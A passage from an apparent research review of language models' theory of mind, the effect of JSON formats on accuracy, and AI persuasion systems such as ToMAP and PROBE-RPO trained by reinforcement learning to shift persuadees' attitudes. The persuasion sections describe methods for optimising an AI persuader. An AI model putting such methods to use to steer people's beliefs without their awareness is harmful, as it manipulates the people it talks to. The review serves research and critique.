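The extra option removed some false alarms but many more correct answers. The gap between the two kinds of story shrank from 35 points to 24, so the models became worse at telling them apart. The sample included only 30 hard negatives. Still, the result suggests a risk in adding "cannot tell" to Daniel's record. It would stop a model from inventing an attitude for him, but the model might also choose it after he has made his attitude clear.

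### Altered theory-of-mind questions

Researchers have been altering false-belief stories for longer. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave models 40 tasks, each with a false-belief story, three matched stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to answer all 16 prompts correctly to solve a task, so a model with an independent 98% chance of answering each prompt correctly would solve only about 72% of the tasks. GPT-3.5 solved 20%. According to the 2024 journal version, GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children.

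Ullman replied in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one of the original stories, someone finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often passed the original story but failed the altered one, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), Shapira and colleagues raised a related worry that a model might pick up on the structure of a familiar test without working out what anyone believes. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

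These results are old, but De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) have since tried the same kind of alteration on newer models in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles because models may have seen the originals in training. The table shows the models' total scores, with two especially hard stories listed separately. An answer could earn half a point if the reasoning was nearly right or the model corrected itself.

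| Model | Other stories (out of 10) | Two hard stories (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with extended reasoning | 10 | 0 |
| Claude, without it | 7 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 |

In one of the hard stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase. Adu then returns to the room, and the model has to predict where he will look for the flower and where he will think it is. The intended answer is the suitcase, because the flower is in plain sight. Claude's response described the story as a classic false-belief task and predicted that Adu would look on the chest.

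De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models fail because the alteration is obvious only to someone who pictures the room. They may be right, but the marking is also questionable. The story ends as Adu walks in, with a statement that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. A person could reasonably answer that Adu will look at the chest first and then notice the flower. The paper gives no human scores for these stories, so we can't tell how many people would give the intended answer.

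In another item, the alteration introduced a new problem. Jake knows that a shoe box contains toys, and the model has to judge whether the statement "he is delighted to find it" is true. DeepSeek-R1 correctly inferred that Jake had no reason to be delighted, but it misread the layout of the question, took the statement to be part of the story, and answered "true".

A follow-up question can also change a model's answer. In another story, Jake himself puts toys in a box and writes "nike shoes" on it. Without extended reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked "Why?", it changed its answer, explaining that Jake had just put the toys there. De Haan and colleagues take such cases as evidence that models often have the ability to solve these problems but don't reliably use it, and that extended reasoning mainly makes them more reliable. Claude's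 score rose from 7 to 10 with extended reasoning, which fits this view, but the test has only ten questions.

Moore and colleagues cite two 2026 studies alongside Ullman's as evidence that models are inconsistent on slightly modified false-belief stories. One is Van Rooy's *Does GPT-4 Have Theory of Mind?*, which concerns a model now several generations old. The other, *Beyond Sally-Anne* by Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, tests models on a word game rather than on modified false-belief stories.

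In the game, two copies of a model each receive a profession and must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Two of the words each suit one profession, a third loosely suits both, and the fourth is a common word unrelated to either. If neither player knows the other's profession, the sensible choice is the unrelated word. Rocca and colleagues ran every game with three prompts. One asked for the word alone, one asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one told the model to think about the other player's identity and knowledge.

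When neither player knew the other's profession, most of the 14 models succeeded in 10% to 30% of games with the last prompt and almost always failed with the others. Each percentage is based on only ten games. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, also struggled here without that prompt, although it succeeded with every prompt in nearly all games where at least one player knew the other's profession. The wording had a large effect, but the last prompt also gives the model a useful hint, as the extra instructions in some versions of MindGames did. If a model answers better after being told to consider what Daniel knows, that doesn't mean it is sensitive to trivial details.

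*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding comparison, in which GPT-4o failed a task that was logically equivalent to one it could do. The actions it predicted also often didn't fit the states of mind it inferred. Ines could see the same mismatch if a model inferred that Daniel badly wants to swim and has no other plans, but predicted that he would stay at home.

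Researchers disagree about what failures like these show. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), Hu, Sosa and Ullman argue that this is partly because the field hasn't settled whether a model should match people's behaviour or the computations behind it. They add that many tests also measure abilities other than theory of mind. DeepSeek-R1's trouble with the shoe box is a good example of this second problem.

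A model's success on a false-belief story is also hard to interpret. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined the internal workings of Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, and found components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The model uses the same kind of computation for tasks that don't involve minds, such as judging what an outdated photograph shows. They leave open whether it also has mechanisms specific to beliefs. A general-purpose mechanism could detect that Adu's memory is out of date but not that he can see the flower. This would explain the mistake, but nobody has tested it.

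*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a broad overview, still describes leading models' strong results on theory-of-mind tests as brittle under simple changes of format. Newer results suggest that models that reason before they answer are less brittle. It is unknown whether their judgements about persuadees are brittle in this way, and a persuasion dialogue rarely resembles a famous test as closely as the story of the flower does.

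### What a JSON record costs

Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changing formatting details such as spacing and punctuation could move a Llama 2 model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in a format such as JSON. The software company dottxt replied that the comparison was unfair because the tests with and without the required format also differed in other ways.

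The dispute involves two separate effects. Asking for JSON in the prompt may distract the model or shorten its reasoning. Constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the format, may push the model towards a different answer. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured both effects in *The Format Tax*, using graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and logic puzzles. The table gives the average change from free-text answers across the three tests, in percentage points, with extended reasoning switched off.

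| Model | JSON requested | JSON requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −8.3 | −12.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | −6.8 | −9.1 |
| GPT-5 nano | −5.9 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +4.7 | +1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.5 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +1.9 | +4.3 |

Answering in a set format instead of free text lowered accuracy for the open models but not for the three newer commercial ones. Across all six open models and four formats, accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it, so most of the loss came from requesting the format.

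Individual answers changed much more than these averages did. When the prompt requested a format, 24.1% of the answers that had been right in free text became wrong, or about 15 of every 100 questions. Accuracy fell by only about four points, so about 11 of every 100 questions must have gone from wrong to right. In total, about a quarter of all answers switched between right and wrong, though some would have done so between two runs of the same prompt.

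Enforcing a format can also produce valid records that contain no answer. GPT-5.4 nano scored 59 points lower on the mathematics questions when the decoder enforced XML, another structured format. It sometimes wrote "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of an answer, and a program would have accepted the record.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) instead reports that the loss comes from enforcing the format rather than requesting it. On 200 school-level arithmetic problems, asking for JSON barely lowered scores, while enforcing it lowered them by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. The request may have done so little harm because these problems are easier and need less reasoning. It is unclear why Llama's loss was so large.

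It is especially puzzling because, under certain conditions, enforcing a format provably can't hurt. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the proof. If Z is the share of probability on the permitted tokens at a step, the probability of writing the correct answer becomes

P(correct, constrained) = P(correct, unconstrained) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Z is never greater than 1, so the constraint can raise a permitted value's probability but cannot lower it. In the earlier example of Daniel's record, the permitted values had a total probability of 0.40. Blocking "unclear" therefore raised the probability of 0 from 0.20 to 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50, which helps if 0 is the correct label.

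The proof assumes that the format permits the correct answer. If the correct answer about Daniel is "unclear", the constraint excludes it. The proof also assumes that the model has already done the same reasoning with and without the constraint. It no longer guarantees anything when the constraint applies to the reasoning, which could be what happened with Llama.

Whether a format constraint has caused an error also depends on what counts as correct. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) gives the example of a model that is about to write "89,000" where the format allows only digits. With the comma blocked, the model might write "890000" instead. A person would say the constraint had ruined a right answer, but Nguyen and colleagues would already count "89,000" as wrong, because a program that expects only digits can't read it.

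Their experiments with open models are consistent with the proof. When the prompt and format were the same, constrained decoding did at least as well as unconstrained decoding. Ruling out impossible answers helped more than enforcing punctuation did, by up to 17.4 points.

Their results also show that the effect of wording can depend strongly on format. One task was to join the last letters of several names. The researchers worded the instructions in three ways, two of which differ only in sentence order. The table gives average accuracy and, after the ±, the standard deviation, which mostly reflects differences between wordings. The decoder enforced the format in both columns.

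| Model | Reasoning inside the JSON record | Free reasoning, then JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.4 ± 19.1 | 68.9 ± 4.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.9 ± 21.6 | 61.4 ± 6.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.4 ± 7.9 | 73.5 ± 10.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 69.1 ± 2.2 | 71.3 ± 5.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.6 ± 28 | 88.8 ± 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77 ± 27 | 91.6 ± 1.0 |

A standard deviation of 27 across three wordings means that at least one of them gave very poor results. For four of the six models, reasoning in ordinary text before answering raised accuracy by at least 14 points and made the wording matter far less. For the results in the free-reasoning column, a second model, Qwen3-32B, turned the reasoning into a record, which may account for part of the gain.

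Lee and colleagues found much the same on harder questions. The open models still lost accuracy when their records included a field for reasoning before the answer. Answering in free text and then converting the answer to a record in a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Extended reasoning before the record improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11. Reasoning first therefore usually removes the loss, provided that it happens outside the record.

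It is unclear how much of this applies to Daniel. Judging his attitude takes less reasoning than competition mathematics, and Lee and colleagues expect smaller losses on simpler tasks. But both groups used simple records, and a record that lists several beliefs with quotations is more complicated. Free reasoning may not help either, since chain of thought lowered the desire scores of most models in PersuasiveToM. For a small open model such as Qwen3-8B, the cautious choice would be to let it describe Daniel in ordinary sentences and then fill in the record, which would use roughly twice as many tokens.

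Some published prompts don't leave room for the model to reason before it answers. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), a model predicts whether a reply changed a ChangeMyView poster's mind and answers only with a JSON record. The record puts the verdict before the justification, so the model can't use the justification to reach the verdict.

### What each check can catch

Shuffling the answer options reveals a model's preference for options in certain positions. Yu and colleagues shuffled the options once per question, which doesn't show which answers were guesses. To find those, a researcher has to ask the same question in several orders, and three options have only six possible orders. Even an answer that stays the same in all six may come from a preference for a word, since a model biased toward "neutral" will choose it in any position.

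Paraphrases can reveal a preference of that kind if they also replace the label words, but they can't reveal an assumption that all the versions share. For example, "Has Daniel changed his mind?" and "Has Ines persuaded Daniel?" both suggest that something has happened. A paraphrase can also change the meaning by accident. If Daniel is willing to go to the lake but has already decided to stay at home, a model could correctly answer that he is "willing" but not "likely" to go. Before counting a changed answer as an error, a researcher should check that people give the same answer to both versions.

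Asking the opposite question helps show whether a model's answer reflects a prediction about people or a bias towards a particular word. The model that leaned towards "no change" on ChangeMyView may reflect an assumption that people rarely change their minds, or a bias towards the word "no". If a researcher asked whether the poster's view had stayed the same, a model with that assumption would switch to "yes", while a model with that bias would keep answering "no". ToMAP, a system trained to persuade, also uses opposite claims to score a persuadee's attitude. The two questions must be true opposites, which "Will Daniel agree?" and "Will Daniel refuse?" are not, because he may do neither. The check also doesn't measure accuracy, since a model that is consistently wrong about Daniel will pass it.

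Repeated sampling shows how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary. It needs a temperature above zero, or the model will look more certain than it is. It can't reveal an error that the wording causes every time. If a prompt leads a model to answer "likely" in all ten runs, the answer will look reliable, and only trying a different prompt would show that it isn't.

An answer can pass all four checks and still be wrong. Three models called John uncertain about studying online privacy, but the label was "Unwilling". They would probably have given the same answer in any order, wording or run, because John said he was uncertain.

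## Persuasion systems that act on predicted beliefs

An estimate of Daniel's beliefs helps Ines only if it improves what she says to him. Researchers can test this by giving a persuader such an estimate and measuring how much more persuasive it becomes. Ma and colleagues' test of TTBYS couldn't separate the effect of the estimate from that of the strategy its persuader also received. ToMAP, first released in 2025, isolates the effect of belief estimates better because it trained the same persuader with and without them.

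### Listing objections and rating them

In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) trained two persuaders, based on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, with three billion parameters each. Each persuader lists reasons why someone might support the opposite of its claim. A separate classifier reads the conversation and estimates how much the persuadee agrees with each of three such reasons, from 0 ("Disagree") to 4 ("Agree"). The persuader's prompt for its next argument includes the reasons and the estimates.

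The persuader draws up its list from the claim alone, not the conversation. If Ines did the same, she might expect Daniel to say that the lake is far away or the weather is unreliable. She would probably not list his taxes, even after he had mentioned them, and she certainly wouldn't list his dislike of her driving. Han and colleagues compared the lists with the reasons that three persuadee models themselves gave and found them similar in meaning (about 74 on a scale where identical texts score 100). But any two reasons on the same topic would be fairly similar, and Han and colleagues give no baseline score for such pairs.

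They built the classifier because zero-shot prompting predicted the persuadee's attitudes poorly.

| Method | Exactly right (%) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.0 | 4.00 |
| Prompting Qwen2.5-3B | 21.7 | 3.86 |
| Prompting GPT-4o | 39.7 | 2.27 |
| Classifier | 59.6 | 1.62 |

The test had equal numbers of all five ratings, so a program that always answered "Neutral" would have a mean squared error of (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 5 = 2. GPT-4o chose the exact rating twice as often as that program would, but its wrong ratings were so far off that its mean squared error was higher.

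The classifier had a big advantage over GPT-4o because it was trained on about 25,000 ratings by Qwen2.5-7B, the same persuadee used in the test, while GPT-4o apparently saw no examples. Some of the 20-point gap may therefore come from the classifier having learned how Qwen uses the rating scale. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one might do much better.

### What the estimates add

To measure persuasion, Han and colleagues have the persuadee rate both the claim, Q, and its opposite from 0 to 4, and combine the two ratings:

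agreement = 0.5 + (s(Q) − s(not Q)) / 8

A persuadee that rates the claim 3 and its opposite 2 scores 0.625. The score includes the second rating because language models sometimes agree with both a claim and its opposite. A persuadee that rates both 4 scores 0.5, the same as one that is neutral about both.

The persuader learns by reinforcement learning. It tries out arguments, and those that receive a higher reward become more likely. The reward is the rise in the persuadee's agreement divided by the largest rise still possible. Moving a persuadee from 0.5 to 0.625 gives a reward of 0.25, while the same increase from 0.75 to 0.875 gives 0.5. The comparison persuader had the same training but received neither objections nor estimates.

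The table shows how far each persuader shifted agreement, in hundredths, first without this information and then with it. Each figure is an average over three collections of topics.

| Persuadee | Qwen-based persuader | Llama-based persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (used in training) | 14.7 → 19.2 | 19.0 → 23.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9 → 11.3 | 17.7 → 18.9 |
| Phi-4 | 16.2 → 22.0 | 28.6 → 30.4 |
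| Average | 14.6 → 17.5 | 21.8 → 24.4 |

The average gain is just under three points for both persuaders, but it is very uneven. When the Qwen-based persuader faced the Llama persuadee, the version with belief estimates did worse on all three collections. Against Phi-4, the version with estimates did better than the one without, but it only matched the untrained Qwen model, which already moved Phi-4 by 21.5 points. Training without the estimates had made the model worse.

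Han and colleagues also tried the Qwen-based persuader on two larger persuadees. The estimates raised its average shift from 7.7 to 12.1 points with Qwen3-Next-80B but made almost no difference with GPT-4o-mini (10.9 and 10.8). This may be because the classifier was trained only on a Qwen persuadee and misjudged some of the others. Its accuracy on each persuadee would test this explanation, but the published accuracy covers only the one it was trained on.

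When Han and colleagues replaced the classifier's estimates with the persuadee's real ratings, the average shift rose only from 19.2 to 19.4 points, so more accurate estimates would hardly have helped with the training persuadee. They conclude that the classifier is reliable. But it was exactly right only 60% of the time, so a persuader may need only a rough idea of which objections are strong. A persuader trained with the list of objections but no ratings achieved an average shift of only 11.9 points, less than the one trained with neither. The paper doesn't include a version trained on randomly shuffled ratings, which would show how much the content of the estimates matters.

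Without training, models gained little from the same information. Adding objections and estimates of the persuadee's beliefs to the prompt raised GPT-4o's average shift from 10.2 to 11.7 points, but encouraging it to think longer gave 12.1. DeepSeek-R1 and the untrained Qwen model did very slightly worse with the information. These models couldn't make much use of the estimates, which resembles the gap Yadav and colleagues reported between inferring mental states and using them.

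### From an inferred state to a reply

In ToMELP, Wang and colleagues tested this step using the models' own estimates. A model reads a dialogue from PersuasiveToM and writes brief notes on each speaker's belief, desire and intention. It then writes a persuasive reply, with or without these notes in the prompt. A model judge scores the reply from 0 to 2 on how far it would shift the listener's attitude, and on how well it fits the inferred states. The table gives both scores, first without the notes and then with them.

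| Model | Judged change of attitude | Fit with the inferred states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 → 0.43 | 0.98 → 1.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.09 → 1.10 | 1.17 → 1.40 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.93 → 1.07 | 1.42 → 1.63 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 1.51 → 1.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.41 → 0.60 | 1.36 → 1.59 |

Every model gained on both scores, but mostly by small amounts. With its notes, Qwen2.5-7B wrote replies that matched the inferred states noticeably better but were hardly more persuasive. Wang and colleagues write that smaller models "can infer, but cannot reliably utilize". This may overstate how well they infer, because Qwen2.5-7B's notes scored only 0.99 out of 2 for consistency with the dialogue and the description of the listener. Errors in the notes could explain why following them more closely hardly made the replies more persuasive.

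The gains were also steadier when the reply had to use cues such as authority or popularity than when it had to argue from supplied facts. Knowing what someone wants may help a model choose a tone more than it helps the model construct an argument.

There is reason for caution about the judge's scores, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge they didn't check against human judgements. The paper also calls the persuader "ER" and the persuadee "EE", but the printed instructions have the judge rate how far EE's reply would move ER. This could be a naming error, but it leaves some doubt about whose attitude the judge was rating. The printed example has a similar problem, because John's labelled belief is that prevention is better than repair, when he has just said that he isn't sure online privacy is relevant.

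### Reading the persuadee directly

ToMAP's classifier has to estimate attitudes from the conversation. PROBE-RPO (Liu et al., October 2026) avoids this estimation. It trains persuaders in PersuArena, a game by the same team in which the persuadee has a secret reason for resisting. After each reply, a program copies the persuadee's side of the conversation, adds a yes-or-no question, reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and discards the copy. It does this for three questions: whether the persuader understands what worries the persuadee, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the persuadee is becoming more open to the proposal.

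Each reading is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", so it lies between −1 and 1. The program averages the three readings and gives the persuader a reward equal to half the change in that average since the previous turn. In one game, a lab manager wants a senior scientist to repeat an experiment before publishing it.

| After the persuader's message | Understands | Persuasive | More open | Average |
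|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 2: presents the extra checks as a gain in credibility | −0.98 | −1.00 | −0.96 | −0.98 |
| Turn 3: proposes a 30-day plan without forms or committees | 0.99 | −0.64 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The message at turn 3 earns about (0.45 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.72, most of the reward for the whole conversation.

PROBE-RPO measures the persuadee's state rather than predicting it. The persuader never sees the readings, but it can learn from training which kinds of message tend to raise them. In the final tests, it has only the conversation to work from. Ines couldn't use the method on Daniel, because she can't question a copy of him.

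The trained persuader asked an open question in about 80% of its first messages, which o3 failed to do in MindGames. Liu and colleagues write that it learned to ask before arguing, without explicit instruction about the phases of a conversation. But the advice in every persuader's prompt begins with "Diagnose first", and a model judge also rewarded early questions during training. The persuader may therefore have mostly learned to follow the advice rather than discovered the tactic itself.

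The complete system won full agreement in 63 of 120 test scenarios (52.5%), compared with 43 (35.8%) for the strongest ablation, which had the same training and the judge's scores but no readings. That is a large difference, but each setting was trained only once, and the paper reports the checkpoint that did best on the test scenarios. The result also depended on how much weight the readings had. When Liu and colleagues doubled that weight, the best rate was only 30.0%.

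The readings tracked outcomes fairly well. Over 720 conversations, the total change in the readings had a rank correlation of 0.735 with the outcome. When one conversation ended in full agreement and another didn't, the first had the larger change about 88% of the time. The last reading comes after the persuadee's final reply, where they usually state their decision, so these figures don't measure how well the readings forecast outcomes. The readings for successful and unsuccessful conversations also diverged within two or three turns, which is better evidence that they can predict the outcome.

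The readings were much worse at separating full agreement from conditional agreement, where the same comparison was right only 62% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the same scenario with the scientist and had pushed the readings to the maximum by turn 6, but the conversation ended without a decision. Messages that spelled out who would do what by when were associated with a 16-point higher chance of full agreement, yet they did worst on the readings. Open questions did best on the readings and had no clear effect on agreement. These results fit well with Bratman's distinction between desire and intention.

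### When the persuadee is a model

The persuadees in ToMAP and PersuArena are language models, and in ToMELP a model judges the replies, so success in these settings may not carry over to people. Liu and colleagues say they haven't tested their persuader with people. In Han and colleagues' one human check, experts read 100 ToMAP conversations and guessed the persuadee's final rating. Their guesses matched it 78% of the time (kappa 0.725). The persuadee's ratings therefore largely fit what it had said, but this doesn't show that the same arguments would move a person. Testing that would require people to rate a claim and its opposite before and after talking to persuaders trained with and without the estimates.

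Liu and colleagues tested their persuader on models it hadn't trained with. Across 60 scenarios, it won full agreement from GPT-5.6 Luna 75% of the time and from Claude Haiku 4.5 45% of the time, compared with 52% for Qwen3-14B, the persuadee it trained with. It beat three untrained persuaders with every persuadee, which might suggest a general skill, though models may also share habits that people don't have. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, eight models played ChangeMyView posters and judged whether a reply had changed their view. They agreed only slightly with the real posters (kappa between 0.08 and 0.18, with GPT-5.5 highest) and considerably more with one another. The real posters were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new content, whereas the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post.

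Simulated changes of belief also differ from real ones in frequency and size. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 391 people in Britain rated their views on three topics before and after reading comments, and six models simulated each person. The people kept their view more often than the simulations did, but moved further when they changed it. The models' average errors ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 on a five-point scale, even when they were given the person's real starting view. Without it they failed altogether, and details of the person's background and personality didn't consistently help. ToMAP instructs its persuadee to start out opposed, so the persuadee's starting view may not resemble any real person's.

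For a persuader, the most worrying difference between simulated and real people is in how they respond when they aren't interested. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, a minority of whom paid. One model read part of a conversation and wrote the customer's next message, and another classified the real and simulated messages. The simulator was close to reality for customers who later bought. Among those who didn't, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with only 13.5% of simulated ones, and the customer seemed to be weighing up the offer in 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest made the future buyers too reluctant and hardly changed the difference between the two groups. A persuader trained on such simulated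 customers would overestimate how well persistence works. PersuArena's persuadees can end a stalled conversation, which should help, but nobody has checked whether they do so as often as real people.

Simulated persuadees can also be too easy to read. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers volunteer more specific details than real ones do. One simulator included 4.8 details per message, such as names and order numbers, compared with 2.6 for people. Practising on such partners gives a persuader less incentive to learn to ask questions. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), a GPT model playing a user argued mainly when the assistant's position was factually wrong. Whether the assistant disagreed with it had much less effect. The simulated user sometimes corrected the view it was supposed to hold. Another GPT model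 and two Claude models behaved more like real users.

The choice of simulated persuadee can decide which persuader looks best. In their belief-tracing study, Moore and colleagues ranked five leading models and a program that only restated its claim every turn. The program came second of the six when an ordinary model was told to play the persuadee, first when that model's prompt also described a network of related beliefs, and last when the simulator updated such a network by rule. A simulated persuadee can also underrate a persuader, since o3 persuaded many people in conversations that would not have persuaded the MindGames bot.
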